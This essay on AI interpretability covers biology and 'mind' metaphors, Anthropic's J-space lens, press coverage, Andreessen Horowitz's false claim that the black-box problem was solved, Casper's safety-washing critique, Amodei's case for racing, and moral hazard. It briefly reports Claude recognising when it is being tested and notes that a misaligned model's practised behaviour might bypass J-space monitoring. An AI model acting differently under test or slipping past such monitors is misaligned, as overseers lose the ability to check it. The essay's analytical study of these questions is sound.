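The comparison with biology starts from how developers make models. Amodei reports that Chris Olah likes to say such systems are grown more than they are built, and compares training to setting the conditions in which a plant or a bacterial colony will grow. Researchers then have to find out what has developed in the model.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and don't guarantee that it operates in others. They describe the field as still searching for the right concepts, and think it needs the kind of descriptive work that led to many breakthroughs in biology. Comparing interpretability to biology is more candid than comparing it to a brain scan, because people know that a biologist can study an animal for years and still be surprised by it.

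Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but tell readers not to take this too literally because features, unlike cells, have no precise definition. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, and no feature was active on all twelve.

Biologists can also expect their discoveries to last. Mice share ancestors, so a mechanism found in one mouse is probably present in the next, and mice will still have it in ten years. AI companies replace their models often, and a mechanism found in Claude Haiku may be missing from its successor.

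Calling a model "grown" can also suggest that nobody is responsible for it. Anthropic chose Haiku's training methods and decided to sell the model, although the company acknowledges that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do.

### What is on Claude's mind

The newest comparison is with thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the July post that announced the Jacobian lens, calls the patterns that the lens detects the "J-space". Each pattern corresponds to a word. According to the post, an active pattern doesn't mean that Claude is saying the word, "just that the word is on its mind". The post also describes Claude as privately noticing that it is being tested, and the lens as a way to see what Claude is "thinking but not saying".

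"On its mind" is a reasonable description of what the lens detects. A word can be on a person's mind without the person believing or intending anything, and a lens reading alone shows little more than that. The experiments also show that the model uses the patterns the lens detects. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and the lens listed "spider" while the model worked out the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They also swapped "France" for "China" in questions about a capital, a language, a continent and a currency, and all four answers changed to match.

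*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind the post, acknowledges that a reading such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" lists words without showing how the model relates them. By the same reasoning, "fraud" might belong to a plan to commit fraud or to a suspicion that someone else has. Some readings make no sense even to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. They also decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model, since a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it. The post says the lens is imperfect and limited to single tokens, but omits this warning about monitoring.

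The post also describes Claude's reactions more freely than the paper does. The researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept tended to appear in the J-space anyway, often with words such as "damn" and "failure", and the post describes this "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". According to the paper, "damn" appeared in 82% of these trials, compared with 30% for a version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It never appeared when the researchers asked Claude to think about the concept. But the researchers warn that they haven't shown that the failure causes these words, which might be a response to the instruction.

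Much of the post compares Claude with the human brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously in parallel. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that those systems can read. Anthropic thinks the J-space plays a similar role, but says its experiments don't show whether Claude feels anything. It claims evidence only about "access consciousness", which means information is available for reporting, reasoning and guiding action.

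Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the paper, under the title *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also listed ways Claude differs from the brain, including its lack of a body and of lasting memory of past conversations. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, saw strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They were not convinced that these representations form a unified whole, but expected many readers to assume the paper had confirmed that they do.

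The third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He preferred the term "working memory" and had no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. The evidence persuaded him that this memory exists, but he expected the lens to give many false positives and to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. His team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests that used foreign languages and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

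News headlines left out such distinctions. Tom's Hardware published Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026), and The News International published Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026). Tom's Guide's headline, *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, adds that the AI "has created its own brain space". Its boldest words, about finding what Claude is thinking, came from Anthropic's own video. In an IBM article, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) observes that admirers and critics alike often took the company to be claiming that its models are conscious.

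Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* was more careful. It noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times, but said near the top that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. The count is weak evidence of hype, because the paper discusses several theories of consciousness and takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

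A harsher reading from the Chinese business site Huxiu, *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), accuses Anthropic of choosing a title, a theory and analogies that suggest an inner life, while admitting that it can't prove one. The article attributes these choices to marketing, arguing that rivals can't disprove a claim to an inner life with a better test score. It also argues that talk of consciousness drew attention away from a more important finding, that Claude can recognise a safety test. The marketing motive is speculation, and Anthropic's post does discuss the finding and calls it concerning, though only after long sections on how Claude thinks.

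Most of this coverage concerned whether Claude has a mind. If readers overestimated the findings, they were mainly mistaken about consciousness rather than safety. The claim to *read* Claude's thoughts is more likely to create false confidence in safety, because people may suppose that a company able to read them would notice any dangerous ones.

### Whether neuroscience makes weak explanations convincing

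*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people find an explanation better when it mentions the brain. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one. Some explanations also included a statement about brain scans or brain regions that was irrelevant to the reasoning. Ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course rated the circular explanations as more satisfying when they included the neuroscience. Experts did not, and they rated the good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was added.

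In *Seeing Is Believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) had students read short articles with faulty reasoning, such as an argument that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain. The students rated the reasoning slightly higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. The result became well known, but it did not hold up when Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people for *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*. When they combined their data with the original results, the image raised ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

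The effect of neuroscience wording has held up better than the effect of brain images. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, again found that students rated explanations more highly when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Adding brain images to the text made no further difference.

These experiments measured how good an explanation seemed, not whether people would trust a machine or approve its release. The workspace theory suggested many of the experiments in Anthropic's post, so the neuroscience there isn't irrelevant padding. But whether the J-space resembles part of a brain doesn't affect how often the lens would detect a dangerous plan. Readers who aren't experts may still rate the lens more highly because of the resemblance. On this evidence, coloured diagrams of a model's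 internals are less of a worry than the words around them.

### The case for metaphors

People who explain this research to the public need comparisons. A literal account of the Jacobian lens begins with a table of derivatives, and few people would read past that. Even the technical vocabulary is full of old metaphors, such as "attention" and "circuit".

Comparisons can also lead to new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests that neuroscientists use on people, and Anthropic tried versions of several of them on Claude. In one, the last word of a sequence depended on the first, sometimes with other words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made Claude worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but not sequences with no gap, as the theory predicts. Nanda agreed that the workspace idea seemed to have led to useful predictions, though he warned against reading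 too much into matches that people notice afterwards.

Those who use these metaphors have been fairly open about their limits. Lindsey and colleagues published their own failure rate, Amodei mostly describes his MRI as a goal, and Anthropic published Nanda's doubts alongside its own paper. This openness is a good answer to accusations of deceiving the public, but it is less reassuring about false confidence, because most people will never read the papers and journalists can pass on only the warnings they notice. Axios repeated the caveat about consciousness, which has a whole section in Anthropic's post. It also reported Anthropic's suggestion that watching the J-space could be key to detecting misalignment, but it didn't mention that a dangerous plan might bypass the J-space, a warning that appears in the paper but not in the post.

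## Claims to the public and lawmakers, and the charge of safety-washing

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told President Biden in an open letter that AI models were no longer black boxes. The firm wrote that supporters of safety rules often raise the black-box problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It made the same claim in evidence to the UK Parliament, as did Martin Casado, one of its partners, at a US Senate forum. Six months after the letter, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper suggested that Anthropic's publicity had helped spread the mistake, and that the company's interpretability research might itself be safety-washing.

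### The letter to President Biden

Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* defended open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. It warned British lawmakers that overbearing rules could cede Western leadership in AI to China, and argued that academics need open models because they cannot afford the computing power to develop large ones themselves. It also claimed that unnamed advancements were "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models", which would give governments less reason to regulate such models.

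The firm's conclusion would not follow even if researchers fully understood how models work. They might discover that a model was dangerous, and anyone who downloads an open model can change it after its developer has checked it.

The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. So did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction from AI, collects what researchers and signers said afterwards. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in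 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

When pressed, Casado conceded that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added that the issue mattered little to him. *Lies and deception* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months after his concession. The If Anyone Builds It page reports no known attempt by the firm or any signer to correct the record with either government.

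### What lawmakers did with the claim

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the firm's evidence several times in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), and repeated its warning that big AI companies might use speculative risks to win protection from competition. The committee also took some positions that the firm would have welcomed. It urged the government to make market competition an explicit aim and to avoid stifling low-risk open models, and it called fears of human extinction exaggerated.

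The committee did not accept that anyone had solved the black-box problem. It said models are called black boxes because it isn't always possible to trace how they turn an input into an output, and gave this as one reason to be unsure how soon they should be used in critical infrastructure. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. The firm's evidence may have helped the case for competition, but other witnesses made that case too. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, for example, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition" an explicit objective.

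In the United States, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine forums with more than 150 experts in 2023 and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap still referred to some AI systems as "black boxes". The senators wrote that such opacity "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, and they encouraged committees to explore whether to require explanations.

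NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reached a conclusion that suited Andreessen Horowitz better. It found too little evidence of extra risk from open models to justify restricting them, though it wanted to keep the option of doing so later. That reason is different from the claim that researchers can now see how the models work.

Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which the governor vetoed that September. *Lies and deception* identifies two false claims that dominated the campaign, neither of which depended on interpretability. One was that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for certain kinds of harm, and the other was that a shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI.

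So there is no sign that the black-box claim changed a policy. Official documents contain only the reasons officials choose to state, so the claim may still have reassured some legislators or members of the public who saw that famous people had signed it. The claim was also unusually easy to refute. A subtler exaggeration from a company with real results would probably meet less resistance, and Casper accused Anthropic of something like this.

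### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared later that month and described features in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, preserves his list. The list is reworded here, with his verdicts on the paper.

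| What Casper thought the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task, such as debugging | 80% | Yes |
| Adapt a model through its autoencoder and beat standard methods of fine-tuning | 20% | No |
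| Show that running a model through its autoencoder removes abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was present in that data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs, such as attempts to trick the model, from poor reconstruction | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
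| Edit behaviours that nobody had chosen by looking at the features first | 5% | No |

Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − *p* for each predicted accomplishment it achieved and subtracting *p* for each one it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to that accomplishment. The total was −0.74, and Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) concludes that the paper "underperformed" his expectations. The score equals the number of predictions that came true minus the number expected. Three came true and his probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper fell short by less than one accomplishment.

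That is weak evidence of anything unusual. If the ten outcomes were independent, Casper's probabilities implied about a one in three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things. He also noted that two of the seven, adapting a model and removing its untrained abilities, would not really count as interpretability.

The list is more useful for the distinction it draws between the first three items and the rest. Earlier papers had already done the first three, and Casper thought none of them would show that sparse autoencoders were better than other methods at any practical task. The others were mostly attempts to do something useful, and he wanted to see them tested against alternatives. Manifold's question was whether at least eight of the ten would happen within a year, for a model roughly as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "No" in June 2025, after its creator presumed that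 they had not happened and invited objections. Eight out of ten was a very high bar, so the result is weak evidence about how much progress there was.

### Chosen examples and publicity

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but objected that Anthropic kept publishing hand-picked examples and what he called "streetlight demos". The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In these demos, researchers look through the features they have found, pick some that make sense, and show that changing them changes the model. This doesn't show whether they could make a change that someone else chose in advance.

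A commenter asked why the steering experiments, in which researchers changed Sonnet's behaviour by adjusting its features, didn't count as practical. Casper answered that Anthropic could have tried to make a list of edits from an earlier paper using sparse autoencoders. It could also have compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning or other ways of steering a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because training an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power before anyone can make any edits. Another commenter suggested the simpler check of adjusting the features for sycophancy and seeing whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changed.

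The same commenter raised a problem with using features as alarms. The paper had a feature for AI systems that become uncontrollable, and some texts that activated it only slightly were clearly about this, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. The commenter chose this example, but if it is typical, an alarm that responded only to strong activations would miss many relevant cases.

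Casper also objected to how Anthropic presented its work. He thought that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" claimed too much, and called them "motte and bailey" claims, in which someone gets attention with a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold reading is that the method makes large models interpretable, and the modest one is that it finds some features people can name. He complained that the paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, that Anthropic did not submit its work to peer review, and that its staff promoted each new paper heavily. He believed the company had arranged for a New York Times article to appear alongside the paper, though he acknowledged that the article included useful criticism.

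Casper said this publicity had led directly to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved, and seemed to have led to at least one claim in a policy memo, a reference to Andreessen Horowitz's statement. The 2024 paper can't have caused that statement, which came six months earlier. If Anthropic's work contributed, it was probably the company's October 2023 research on sparse autoencoders, which studied a small one-layer model. Andreessen Horowitz would then have extended that result to the whole AI sector. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence, because the firm never said which advancements it meant.

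### The replies to Casper

Several people who commented on *EIS XIII* thought Casper had blamed the wrong party. One pointed out that Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained, although the scariest one no longer looked like a roadblock. Anthropic's paper also had a section on the team's inability to evaluate its results properly. Another commenter said the investors were lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype.

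Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues had explained well how much remained to be done, but replied that the public's misconception must have come from somewhere and that he expected Anthropic's broad claims had contributed. A third commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to guard against hostile readers misusing their words, but admitted that this might not be worth the effort. No wording would stop a firm willing to invent a conclusion, but a narrower title or headline could help honest readers who see nothing else.

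Others defended the research itself. They argued that nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on large models until someone tried, and that researchers outside the big companies couldn't run that test, though they could do Casper's other experiments. They added that eye-catching results attract people to the field. A commenter who shared some of Casper's concerns answered that people systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability work and that the company could do something about it. To the commenter, this seemed especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous faults.

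Olah gave a fuller account of the remaining problems that July in "The Next Five Hurdles", an article in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The company asked readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and few people who had read about the May paper in a newspaper would have seen them.

### Telling safety-washing from enthusiasm

Since safety-washing can be unintentional, a company can't answer the charge by showing that its researchers believe in their work. Outsiders usually can't tell what a company believes, but they can compare what it told an audience with the evidence it had, and see how it responded when someone pointed out a problem.

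Andreessen Horowitz said that the integrity of open models was assured, though no research had come close to showing this. Anthropic's broad claims were about features, and it said in its paper that it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. Casper has a fair case that those claims were hype, but they did not describe Claude as safe.

A warning helps only if it reaches the people who heard the claim. The sentence that Andreessen Horowitz sent to Biden and the UK Parliament had no qualification. Olah gave his warning in the same newspaper article that announced the result, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Readers of a short promotional post may have missed it, although Casper himself says that even Anthropic's posts usually mentioned that there was more to do.

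A claim also deserves a more careful check when the speaker stands to gain from it, though that doesn't make the claim false. Andreessen Horowitz used its claim to argue against rules that might affect its investments. Anthropic didn't use its paper to argue for a weaker law or for permission to release a model, but a reputation for safety helps the company hire people and sell its products.

The two cases differ most in what happened after the criticism. Casado left the claim up, and Carmack said he didn't care much about the issue. Casper mainly criticized Anthropic for a lack of comparisons, and the company has since published some. For example, its auditing-game tests of natural language autoencoders included agents that had other tools but no autoencoder, and it reported that even the better-equipped agents usually lost. A company interested only in looking safe would have had little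 reason to publish that result.

By these standards, the letter to Biden was safety-washing on behalf of open models in general. It is harder to say whether it was also a lie. Nanda's comment suggests that whoever wrote the sentence should have known better, but Carmack's admission suggests that at least one signer was merely careless.

The case against Anthropic is much weaker. Casper said only that he was "starting to wonder" how far safety-washing explained the team's research. Hand-picked examples without comparisons are consistent with safety-washing, but they are also common in young fields, where researchers first try to show that something is possible. The suspicion would have been stronger if Anthropic had kept avoiding comparisons for years. Internal records of managers choosing projects for their publicity value or burying an embarrassing result would be even better evidence, but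 Casper didn't offer any.

Researchers can be enthusiastic without misleading anyone. On the If Anyone Builds It page, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, had answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active parts of the model were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. When they suppressed the parts for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

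Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration hard, because he had never seen anyone find and remove a fault in a language model's thinking in this way. He also made clear how little of the model it explained. The same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program, he said, and the demonstration brought nobody closer to understanding how language models talk like people.

### Claims made since 2025

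Statements as bold as the one in the letter to Biden are hard to find in 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 Andreessen Horowitz signed another open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with Microsoft, Meta and other companies. They again argued that openness is good for safety and urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They said that many outside researchers could examine how open models behave, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. This time they didn't claim that anyone had solved the black-box problem, and they admitted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since developers can't control a model once they have released it.

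This is a much better argument, though the companies' claim that anyone can "inspect" open models could mislead readers who don't know how little people can learn from the numbers inside a model.

The venture capital firm SignalFire has also questioned how the AI industry talks about its own ignorance. *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026) calls the idea that "we don't understand AI" a persistent narrative, but it also cites a New York Times article on how interpretability researchers are still struggling to map even small parts of AI models.

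The closest recent equivalent from an AI company is probably Anthropic's talk of finding what Claude is thinking but not saying. This could easily give people too much confidence, but the company published outside criticism alongside it and did not use it to argue against a law. Anthropic's staff have also told policymakers and the public that they don't understand their models. On a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, an Anthropic interpretability researcher compared a model to a horse that stops for no obvious reason and might only whinny when the rider asks why.

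Researchers outside the companies have told the US government much the same. *AI Action Plan RFI*, a March 2025 submission whose contributors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, describes AI systems as "black boxes" and presents interpretability as the key to American leadership in AI. People who want support for a field have an incentive to stress its unsolved problems, while investors have an incentive to say that the work is finished. Most of the field agrees with the researchers that it isn't finished.

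A company can also exaggerate its ignorance. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accuses the industry of pretending not to know things about AI that it does know. The article argues that when a model behaves well in one test and badly in another, much of the explanation is that the model responds to text with similar text, and "we know how that part works". The article accepts Amodei's point that people don't understand how the connected neurons inside a model work.

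## Interpretability as a reason to keep building more capable models

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei's April 2025 essay, makes the best-known argument for admitting that a company doesn't understand its models while continuing to build bigger ones. In it, Amodei looks forward to an MRI scan for AI.

### The bus and the race

Amodei's first premise was that nobody can stop AI progress, although people can influence what gets built first and how companies release it. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. He saw interpretability as one way to steer, because researchers might learn to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He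 therefore wanted to help interpretability mature before models reach that level.

He expected the MRI scan to take five to ten years, so by his own dates it would arrive between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after powerful AI might. He proposed putting more researchers on the problem, requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thought the restrictions could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that it could use part of that lead for interpretability research before building the most powerful systems. A year or two wouldn't close the gap, so the argument also depends on the research speeding up or powerful AI arriving late.

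Anthropic's nearer goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei didn't define this. On a modest reading, an inspection would have to find more than half of a model's serious defects without flagging many sound models. As of December 2026, published results are well short of that. In Anthropic's own auditing game, AI agents with natural language autoencoders won at most 15% of the time. Human teams might do better, but there seems to be no public test that would show the goal is achievable by the deadline. Anthropic does publish progress on other goals. In October 2026 it marked one as complete ahead of its January 2027 deadline, having built an automated system that attacks its safeguards against biological weapons.

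Meanwhile, the models have been improving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI had released on how well its models predict text from a fixed collection before any later training. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Interpretability has no comparable measure, so nobody can say how far behind it is.

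### A warning or a licence

Readers can take the essay as a warning. Amodei said that people outside the field were right to be alarmed, that developers' ignorance of their own creations was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, and that he was "very concerned" about deploying extremely powerful systems without better interpretability. From those statements alone, a reader would expect him to conclude that companies should wait.

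He didn't, because his first premise leaves little room for waiting. In a footnote he doubted that any slowdown was possible even among companies in democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. None of his remedies requires a developer to hold back a model it can't explain. The closest is his idea of using up some of a national lead, which depends on the export controls working first. A company could accept everything in the essay and keep building, as long as it also paid for research, and this reading worries critics.

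The same footnote makes an exception for truly compelling evidence of danger, which might make a slowdown "just barely possible". Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of such a "smoking gun". On this view, companies keep building more capable models while they do the research that could justify stopping. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critical forum post, describes the company's strategy similarly, as encouraging the West to race and betting that companies and politicians will change course more easily once the smoking guns are clearer. The bet looks worse if Greenblatt is right that evidence from inside a model would persuade few of the people who matter.

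Karpf (2026) rejects the premise about the bus in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that emerging technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. If so, the speed of AI development is partly a political choice, and we should not treat it as fixed when deciding how much understanding is enough.

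Amodei has also cited interpretability as evidence of Anthropic's motives. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, the host suggested that a cynic might dismiss the company's mission as marketing. Amodei's first counterexample was its early investment in interpretability, which he said had no commercial value for about four years. He did not claim that this research showed Claude to be safe, and he told the audience that "there's no way to be sure" what a model can do before release. Still, a listener could easily confuse evidence of the company's motives with evidence that its model is safe.

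### The field's record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei's essay the following month in AI Frontiers. They reviewed the field's best-known methods and argued that none had held up over time.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and maps meant to show which pixels matter to an image model barely change when layers of the model are given random values. In 2021 a team studying BERT found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they tried another dataset. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. By March 2025 DeepMind was cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had performed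 worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute this to a mismatch between advanced models, whose parameters take up terabytes, and the explanations researchers want, which must be short enough to keep in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, engineers could probably have built something far simpler instead. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen. Their advice is to spend less on this kind of research and, when planning strategy, to "assume it will not work out".

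This is sound planning advice even if the forecast is wrong. A developer who wrongly assumes that interpretability will fail spends too much on other safeguards, which is a less serious mistake than wrongly assuming it will succeed and ending up with very powerful models and no good way to check them.

The forecast is less convincing. The point about terabytes counts against explaining a whole model, but a tool could find one kind of fault without doing that. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons and adjusts them, for instance to make a model more honest. That is also interpretability in the broad sense, so they object to building up from small parts, not to looking inside. They also wrote before natural language autoencoders, which led Anthropic to faulty training data in 2026, so their verdict that returns had been "roughly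 nonexistent" doesn't cover that finding.

### When a safety tool adds to the risk

Even a tool that works can leave people worse off, if its owner takes more risk because of it. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a company makes *N* deployments, each with a probability *q* of a serious accident, so that it expects *Nq* accidents. An interpretability tool multiplies the risk of each deployment by *r*, which is less than 1, and the confidence it brings multiplies the number of deployments by *k*. The company now expects

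*kN* × *rq* = *rk* × *Nq*

accidents. The total rises whenever *rk* is greater than 1.

A company that makes 100 deployments, each with a 1% risk of an accident, expects one accident. If the tool removes a fifth of the risk from each deployment (*r* = 0.8) and the company makes 110 deployments instead of 100 (*k* = 1.1), it expects 0.88 accidents, so the total risk falls. If the company makes 150 deployments, it expects 1.2 accidents, so the total risk rises even though each deployment is safer.

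The second company may have knowingly accepted more risk because it thinks that 50 extra hospitals with an AI system are worth a fifth of an accident, although the patients who bear the risk might disagree. A company that misjudges *r* is in a worse position, because it doesn't know how much risk it has accepted. Suppose it believes that its tool halves the risk, so it doubles its deployments to 200 and expects the total to stay at one accident. But the tool catches only 15% of the serious defects that cause accidents, which is about how often the best agents won the auditing game. Even if the company fixes every defect it catches, *r* is 0.85 and the expected number of accidents is 1.7. The entire increase comes from false confidence and could happen without anyone at the company being reckless.

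Deployments can also become riskier without becoming more numerous, and in the model this too is a rise in *k*. A company that moves its system from drafting emails to approving mortgages has taken on more risk without adding a customer. In his essay, Amodei pointed out that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. He added that interpretability could help set those limits, and that Anthropic would try to turn this into a commercial advantage. Its plan for those markets therefore involves a higher *k*. Whether that is bad depends on whether *r* falls enough to compensate.

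### Drivers and safety devices

Road-safety researchers have argued about the same effect for half a century. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) started from engineering studies which implied that annual road deaths in the United States would be 20% higher without the safety devices the law required in cars. He found that the regulations had not reduced deaths, partly because people would have bought some of the devices anyway and partly, he argued, because protected drivers took more risks. If riskier driving were the whole explanation, *r* would be about 0.83 and *k* about 1.2, which cancel out. Figures over time, though not comparisons between states, suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars but harmed pedestrians.

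Later work mostly found a smaller effect or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used data on seat belt use in each US state. It found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive carelessly.

Antilock brakes are a better example for Peltzman's side. *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) compared Munich taxis with and without them, and both groups had accidents about equally often. Observers who rode as passengers found that the drivers with antilock brakes drove less carefully.

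James Hedlund (2000), reviewing this kind of research in *Risky Business*, argued that people are more likely to offset a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and if nobody stops them. AI developers notice their own tools, have a lot to gain from an earlier or wider release, and face few laws that prevent one. In these respects they are more like the taxi drivers than like a motorist with a seat belt. But unlike drivers, who soon learn what their brakes can do, developers may never find out what their interpretability tools have missed. These comparisons don't give a value for *k*, and nobody appears to have measured one for an AI company.

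### Whether companies would go as fast anyway

Perhaps *k* is 1. If competition sets the pace of development, companies will train and release the same models whatever their interpretability teams report, and any tool with *r* below 1 is pure gain.

Anthropic's staff have given reasons to keep building more capable models that don't depend on understanding the models or how to align them. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cited the lack of regulation, the competitiveness of the industry and the benefits of deploying powerful AI. The post considered it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment (getting models to behave as intended) well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had. *The Checklist*, an essay on what the company would have to get right, called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the first phase, subject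 to safety constraints, because safety research needs access to the best models.

Another reason is influence over other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic's example does more to move rivals toward better practices when Anthropic is ahead, though he acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes this as racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety as well. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top badly inadequate.

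So the objection is strong for training new models but weaker for deployment, since a bank that won't use a model it can't explain isn't responding to a race between AI companies. The objection also assumes that companies can't change their pace, but Anthropic changed its pace slightly in late 2026.

### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. After testing the model's capabilities, Anthropic could not rule out that it would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic did not cite interpretability as a reason for the safeguards.

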